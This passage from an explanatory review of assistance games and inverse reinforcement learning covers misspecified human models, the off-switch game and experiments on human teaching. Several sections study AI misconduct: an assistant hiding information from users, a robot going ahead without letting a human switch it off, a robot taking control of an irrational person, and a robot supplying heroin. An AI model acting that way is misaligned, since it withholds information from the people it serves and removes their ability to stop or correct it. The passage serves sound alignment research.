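Some errors in the human model do no harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derive exact conditions for this. The longer paper covers three standard models: a perfectly rational human, a Boltzmann-rational human, and a "maximal causal entropy" human, who balances reward against keeping future choices random. An error is tolerable if the robot still infers a reward that ranks policies as the true reward does or, by a weaker standard, has the same best policies.

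For example, if a robot assumes β = 1 and people really have β = 5, then with enough data it will infer that differences in value are five times as large as they are, but it will still rank the options correctly. A wrong discount factor is more serious. Someone with γ = 0.7 will take an immediate prize worth 1 over a prize worth 1.5 in two steps, because they discount the later prize to 0.735. A robot that assumes γ = 0.98 will conclude that the later prize is worth at most about 1.04, and might then choose the wrong prize for them when both are available immediately.

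Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by adding the smoothness condition and measuring error in the reward's parameters. They accept that a small disagreement about rewards could lead to a large difference in results in a new environment, so they don't bound how well the robot will perform there.

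### Mistakes that reveal more

Human limits can even help a robot if it models them correctly. In all three environments that *Human irrationality* tested, some irrational people revealed more about their rewards than rational people did. The paper also proves that some kinds of irrationality can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour.

Suppose a distant prize is worth 10 and a nearby one is worth either 2 or 8. A rational person with plenty of time walks to the distant prize in either case, so a robot watching learns nothing about the nearby prize's value. A short-sighted person who values the distant prize at half its worth goes to the nearby prize if it is worth 8 and to the distant one if it is worth 2. A robot that knows the person is short-sighted in this way learns the nearby prize's value from a single trip.

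Good performance can hide preferences in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning but whose average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only their favourite action in each situation. A robot could learn that someone likes tea best without learning whether they prefer coffee to water, which it would need to know if the tea ran out. If the person is Boltzmann-rational while learning, the robot can recover more of their preferences, though the paper notes the usual drawback that such a person must know the value of every action.

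### A reason to hide information

A robot's model of the human can also affect what it lets people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player may see only part of the world. It defines observation interference as an assistant giving the person less information than another action with the same effects and rewards would have given.

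In one example, someone must choose between two settings for a computer command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The assistant can show a full manual, which reveals which setting is better and by how much, or a summary, which reveals only which is better. Someone who reads the summary therefore values the better setting at 4. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the average rewards are:

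| Rationality (β) | Summary | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

At β = 1, the assistant should hide the manual because the person makes more mistakes with it. Half the time, the manual reveals that little is at stake, and a Boltzmann human makes more mistakes when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest instead that people are more likely to misread a long document, but the Boltzmann formula does not include length. At β = 0.5, the manual is better, so an assistant that overestimated β could withhold useful information while trying to help. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β, there is a game in which the best assistant for a Boltzmann-rational human must interfere, even if neither player has any private information.

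The simulations also included a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees one of the numbers for every product. The assistant sees the other number for two products, and can hide any product's number from the person, who then won't choose that product. If the person would otherwise choose at random, hiding four products raises the average value from 1.00 to 1.21, but leaves only one product, so the assistant makes the choice. If the person always picks the product with the highest number they can see, hiding four lowers the average from 1.33 to 1.21. In the simulations, hiding as much as possible was likewise best with the least rational people, and began to lower the average value as people became more rational.

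An assistant has another reason to interfere when people don't try to teach it their preferences. Suppose an assistant will later have to choose either a graphics computer or a general-use computer for someone. Only general-use machines are available now, so the person's choice won't reveal which type they prefer. The assistant can find out by making one of the machines look like the graphics type. The person could avoid this by using their choice as a code for their preference, but they would have to agree on the code with the assistant. Letting people state their preferences is much easier, and Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need to interfere if it and the person can send each other messages freely.

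### Whether to let a limited person press the off switch

If people make mistakes, a robot also has a reason not to let them stop it. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017, reduces this problem to a single decision. A robot with a plan can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then allows the plan or switches the robot off.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats this as a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one. The message is a record of the human's choices between pairs of options, and the robot uses it to estimate the human's utility for the plan. Random noise with standard deviation σ affects the human's judgement of each option.

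Let the status quo be worth exactly 0, and let the robot's estimate of the plan's value have mean μ and standard deviation s. Their formula for the value of deferring then simplifies to

μ · Φ(μ/D) + (s²/D) · φ(μ/D), where D = √(s² + 2σ²)

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number, and φ is its density. If μ = 1, carrying out the plan immediately is worth 1, and deferring is worth:

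| Robot's uncertainty (s) | Human makes no errors (σ = 0) | Human is noisy (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.06 |

A robot that is uncertain about the plan should always defer to a human who makes no errors. With a noisy human, it should defer only if it is uncertain enough for the human's knowledge to outweigh their mistakes, so a robot with no uncertainty should never defer. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. If consulting the human has a cost, a robot that is certain of their utility won't defer even to someone who never makes errors.

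These calculations assume that the robot knows how noisy the human is. If s = 1 and the human makes no errors, but the robot believes that σ = 2, the robot will go ahead without asking. The expected loss is only 0.08, but the human has no chance to stop a plan they know is bad.

Benavoli and colleagues identify a likely cause of this mistake. Some choices, such as between a safer job and a more interesting one, involve values that a person can't rank. If someone has to choose anyway, they may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat this as noise, and so will give their choices less weight in the cases where their values conflict. They propose letting people say they can't compare the options, and having the robot learn several utility functions.

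Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if a robot could override an irrational person's behaviour, and its only goal was to maximise that person's reward, it would take control whenever the person failed to maximise it. They note that their mathematics doesn't yet represent self-determination, so nothing in the calculation counts against taking control.

### Whether a deployed robot corrects itself

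Researchers also disagree about what happens when a designer computes the best policy for a game with the wrong model of the human and then deploys that policy among real people. Critics fear that the robot will steer people towards goals that are easy to satisfy. If it gives someone heroin, the person will ask for more. A robot that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational will take the request as confirmation that the person likes heroin.

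Defenders of assistance games reply that this scheme requires two systems. One estimates the reward by a fixed rule, and the other has an accurate model of how people behave and uses it to exploit the rule. In an assistance game, a single policy both estimates the reward and chooses actions, and the goal is fixed from the start. The robot therefore can't expect its actions to shift its belief in a particular direction. It might give someone heroin as a test and misunderstand the result, but it wouldn't do so in order to be misled.

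The puzzle example supports the defenders on this point. Under its original model, the robot expects the person to give up 52.5% of the time, which would lower its belief that they want the puzzle solved to 4.8%. It expects them to succeed the other 47.5% of the time, which would raise that belief to 100%. The average is 0.525 · 0.048 + 0.475 · 1 = 0.5, which equals the robot's starting belief, so under that model it has no way to bias the result.

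But that calculation uses the robot's model of the person. The real person always gives up, so the robot's belief always falls to 4.8%, and anyone who knew that the person always gives up could have predicted the fall. Although the robot doesn't rig the evidence, it doesn't correct its error, because none of its hypotheses includes a person who wants the puzzle solved and can't solve it. The defenders concede that such a policy may be suboptimal in the real world and hard to predict there. The critics add that the robot has no concept of rigging beyond the rule it was given for connecting behaviour to reward, so it would not treat supplying the heroin as wrong.

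A designer could catch some of these failures by checking the robot's predictions. If 20 people in a row gave up on the puzzle, the robot would conclude that none of them wanted it solved. Yet its model gives that outcome a probability of about 1 in 400,000, which should make the designer suspicious. The same check would not catch a robot that had reversed both the reward and the planner, because its predictions would all be correct.

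## Whether people teach in the way the theory needs

A robot that expects teaching relies on its user to try to teach and to teach informatively. If the robot follows the equilibrium that Fisac and colleagues describe, the user also has to track what it believes. There is good evidence that people try to teach. Their teaching usually helps, though less than they think, and only some of them track a learner's beliefs, even in small laboratory tasks.

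### Showing and doing

The experiments most relevant to assistance games date from 2016. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues first asked 59 people to move through a grid to one of three possible goals. Some people only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clear earlier than another. People who were showing a partner the goal took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach it. Those showing the goal did this even though arriving there would have revealed it anyway.

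The second experiment had 58 participants and is closer to an assistance game. Each person crossed a grid to reach a yellow tile worth 10 points. There were orange, purple and cyan tiles on the way, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Everyone played all eight, knowing each time which colours were safe.

One group's instructions were simply to earn points. The other group also earned points, but knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. This changed how they moved:

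| | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Average number of times people returned to a tile | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Walking back and forth over safe tiles is a good way to teach a literal observer, even though it looks pointless. Suppose the observer thinks people step onto a purple tile half the time if purple is safe and a tenth of the time if it is dangerous. Each step onto purple then multiplies the observer's odds that purple is safe by five, so three steps turn even odds into 125 to 1.

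Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, built this into a model of the demonstrator, whose reward for each move is

R + κ · [b′(θ) − b(θ)]

Here R is the points from the grid, b(θ) and b′(θ) are a literal observer's belief in the true reward function before and after the move, and κ is how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. This model explained the showing group's behavior significantly better than ordinary planning did for seven of the eight reward functions, but did so for only one in the doing group.

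A standard inverse reinforcement learning program also inferred the rewards more accurately from the showing group, even though it assumes that nobody is teaching it. This supports the assumption in Milli and Dragan's proof that people do at least as well with a literal robot when they teach as when they don't.

But teaching carried no penalty in this experiment. People lost no points for stepping on safe tiles or taking extra steps, and the two groups scored about the same. In most assistance games, a detour delays the reward, and these results don't show how much delay people would accept to teach.

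### What a robot gains by expecting teaching

Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations from the coloured grid to a literal robot and a pragmatic one. Each robot initially assigned equal probability to the eight reward functions, watched a demonstration, and guessed the function that was then most probable. The pragmatic robot used the 2018 model of a demonstrator who cares about teaching.

The pragmatic robot did worse with people who were only doing the task, as the ranking theorem predicts. It also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, though it should have had a clear advantage with them. This second difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that expecting teachers is harmful when people teach.

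The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one when simulated teachers followed the model exactly, so real teachers must differ from the model in some way that affects the robot's performance. One difference is that not everyone in the showing group seems to have taught. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the doing group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of people in the showing group.

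Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture of teachers and literal people. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person chooses each move by the pedagogic rule with probability α and by the literal rule otherwise. The best single value for the showing group was α = 0.5, though individuals varied widely. Even α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 predicted people far better than either rule alone, probably because each rule gives almost no probability to some moves that people make. But the pragmatic robot inferred the rewards no more accurately when it used the blended model. They conclude that people depart from the model in ways nobody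 has identified, and that the literal robot is more robust to those departures.

Human observers of the same demonstrations did benefit from expecting a teacher. In the 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 demonstrations to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. They told half the observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator really was teaching, and 1.14 times as high when the observer expected teaching. For an observer who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, actual teaching would raise accuracy to 78%, and expecting teaching would raise it to 73%.

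Telling observers to expect a teacher helped them about as much whether or not the demonstrator was teaching. A perfect reasoner would have become less accurate by wrongly expecting a teacher, so the instruction may have helped just by making people watch more closely. Still, the contrast with the pragmatic robot suggests that the problem was the robot's particular model of teaching, rather than expecting teaching at all. The comparison is rough because the observers judged one colour at a time, while the robots had to get all three right.

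Aboody and colleagues give another estimate of the benefit. The ideal learner in their block-machine experiment assumed that a helpful teacher had chosen the examples, and they compared it with one that took the examples to be random. The table shows how many of the 20 teachers made each learner more than 95% sure of the right rule:

| Rules the learner considered | Expects a helpful teacher | Expects random examples |
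|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 13 |
| 120 | 5 | 2 |

Expecting a teacher helped a little at the 95% threshold and made no difference at 50%. The number of possible rules had a much larger effect, so a designer may gain more from making sure that the user and the robot work from the same set of possible goals than from choosing between a literal and a pragmatic robot.

### Twelve people and two robots

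The demonstrators in these experiments never met their learners. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, worked directly with a pragmatic robot and a literal one to cook meals on a screen. There were three ingredients, two to five possible recipes and two rounds, so nobody could finish a meal without the robot's help. The robot moved first in each round.

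The experimenters introduced the pragmatic robot as a "student" that expected teaching, and the literal robot as an "observer" that would learn by watching the person do the task as well as possible. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic robot was significantly more successful with five. Its advantage across all games was marginally significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the twelve participants preferred the pragmatic robot, and nine found it easier to work with.

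Each person played the five-recipe game once with each robot, so the only clear difference in success comes from 24 games. The labels may also have influenced people's opinions of the robots. Ordinary users won't have an experimenter to tell them which kind of robot they have.

But many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If these descriptions are accurate, people taught even the robot that supposedly did not treat their choices as teaching, as Fisac and colleagues would predict. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary and point out that teaching may be harder in games longer than two rounds.

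### Whether teachers track what a learner knows

Everyone who learned from the coloured grid started out knowing nothing about the colours, so demonstrators could give them all the same lesson. In an assistance game, however, what the human should do next depends on what the assistant has already inferred. Some mistakes are easy to see, and the human can correct them without thinking much about the assistant's beliefs. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study, for example, participants broke misplaced blocks. Teaching is harder when the human has to work out what the learner is missing.

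*Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025) used a route-finding task to test whether people teach in the way the theory needs. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in detail and repeats it with language models. A learner moves down a network of points, collecting a reward at each one. The learner knows only some of the links between points and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the whole network and the route the learner took, then reveals one link.

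The ideal teacher works out what the learner probably knows and chooses the link x that maximises

U(x) = Σ P(K | route) · [V(K ∪ {x}) − V(K)], summed over K

Here K is a set of links the learner might know, and V(K) is the reward from the best route that uses only those links. A much easier method is to reveal the link whose two ends have the largest total reward, without considering the learner.

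Suppose the learner takes a route with rewards of 1, 1 and 10, and misses a separate route with rewards of 5, 5 and 5. The easy method picks the link between the 1 and the 10, because those rewards total 11, while two 5s total only 10. The learner has just used that link, so the hint is useless.

The ideal teacher reveals a link on the missed route. If the learner was equally likely to know or not know each of that route's three links, seven combinations of missing links would explain the choice. Any one hint completes the route in one of those seven cases and adds 3 points, so it is worth an average of 3/7 points, or about 0.43.

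People's scores on this task formed two clusters. One group taught much as the ideal teacher would, and the other used something like the easy method. Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples for learners, and the results, in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, also fit the idea that some people represent a learner's beliefs. But a robot that assumed everyone does so would be wrong about a substantial group of its users.

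The same person can also switch methods. After practising on networks where the easy method gave the right answer, people relied on it more and did worse on networks where it failed. During the practice, a robot could not have told which method a teacher was using, because both would have given the same hints. *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*, a 2026 review, argues that theories of teaching do not distinguish the purpose of teaching from the way teachers achieve it, and leave out simple heuristics like those behind teaching in some non-human animals.

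People taught better when the experimenters asked them, before each hint, to mark three links that the learner might not know. The improvement lasted after the prompts stopped. Many of those who used the easy method could therefore reason about the learner but didn't do so unprompted. A robot might similarly improve its user's teaching by occasionally asking what they think it has misunderstood.

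Conversation alone doesn't always have this effect. Aboody and colleagues describe an earlier study in which college students tutored eighth-graders about the circulatory system for up to two hours. The tutors could ask questions throughout, but they tended to overestimate how much their students knew and sometimes failed to notice or correct misconceptions.

Most of the language models that Harootonian and colleagues tested taught more like the ideal teacher than people did. GPT-4o came closest to people in both average score and variability. If designers follow Laidlaw and colleagues' suggestion and use a language model to play the user when training an assistant, the simulated user might therefore track the assistant's knowledge much better than real users would. The models also responded to prompting differently from people. They marked sensible links when asked, but this didn't reliably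 improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse.

### Teaching when the learner's state is visible

A robot could display its beliefs so that people don't have to estimate them, but *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that teaching would still be difficult. In its experiment, 749 people tried to train virtual dogs to walk home along a row of four tiles. After each move, the person gave the dog a reward or punishment between −1 and 1. A panel showed which direction the dog currently preferred on every tile, and half of the participants could also preview how their feedback would change those preferences.

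The task is tricky because the dog starts on the tile next to its home and won't learn what to do on the other tiles unless it visits them. The best strategy is to teach it to walk the wrong way first, using as little reward and punishment as possible, and then to reverse the lesson tile by tile. This takes 11 steps on average. Chuang and colleagues proved that an optimal teacher who knows how the dog learns needs the same number of steps however much the dog values future rewards.

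For people, it made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of dogs that people trained successfully within 40 steps, where γ is the weight a dog gives to future rewards:

| γ | Without preview | With preview |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.1 | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| 0.45 | 35.2% | 36.9% |
| 0.9 | 24.6% | 21.9% |

The preview had no significant effect on the success rate, though it slightly reduced the number of steps successful teachers needed. Everyone could see the dog's preferences, so not knowing what it had learned can't explain most of the failures. People also had to plan several lessons ahead, including lessons they would later have to undo.

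People did best at teaching dogs that responded strongly to immediate feedback and ignored the future. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that a simpler robot may be easier to teach.

The figures make people look somewhat worse at teaching than they were. Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 of the 2,247 dogs because those dogs learned faster than the optimal strategy would have taught them, and attributed this to luck and misunderstanding. But the optimal strategy takes 11 steps on average, so an optimal teacher would sometimes need fewer.

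Chuang and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people failed to teach simple learners to follow a path through a 3 × 3 grid. The learners found loops that earned more praise than punishment and kept repeating them. A likely explanation is that people use praise to say that a move was right, while the learner treats it as a reward to collect. The teacher expects the learner to understand what the praise is for, and a learner that takes it too literally will learn the wrong lesson from sensible feedback.

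### How many steps people reason

Even a person who correctly tracks the robot's belief must also know how the robot will interpret the next action, which depends on how many steps of reasoning about each other the two carry out.

Economists study this kind of reasoning with a guessing game called the beauty contest. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If you think the others will choose at random, you should expect an average of about 50 and say 33. If you think they have all worked that out, you should say 22, and one more step of reasoning gives 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to say 0.

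Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, cite research by Colin Camerer and others showing that models of such step-by-step reasoning get their predictive power from the first few steps. Their account of demonstrations focuses on a person who thinks about how a literal observer will interpret each action. They describe the problem this person is solving but don't claim to know how people solve it.

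The demonstrations in the coloured grid are therefore evidence that people do a limited amount of teaching, aimed at a literal learner. They don't show that people reach the equilibrium with a pragmatic learner. The loops are a hint that people don't, or at least didn't in that experiment, because a demonstrator who trusted the observer to recognise a lesson could have stepped on each safe colour once and moved on.

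People do seem able to judge how well a speaker reasons when they are the ones listening. Suppose a speaker can use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and says "blue". A literal listener thinks the blue square and the blue circle are equally likely. A listener who expects the speaker to choose the clearest word will pick the square, because "circle" would have identified the circle. But if the speaker is a young child who didn't consider which word was clearest, the second listener may well be wrong.

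Mayn, Loy and Demberg ran two experiments with ambiguous messages of this kind, comparing children and adults as speakers (*Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*). Listeners' interpretations depended partly on how well they thought the speaker could reason. A robot that could make the same judgment wouldn't have to treat everyone as a teacher or everyone as literal, though the language models that Bila and colleagues tested made little use of differences in speakers' reasoning ability.
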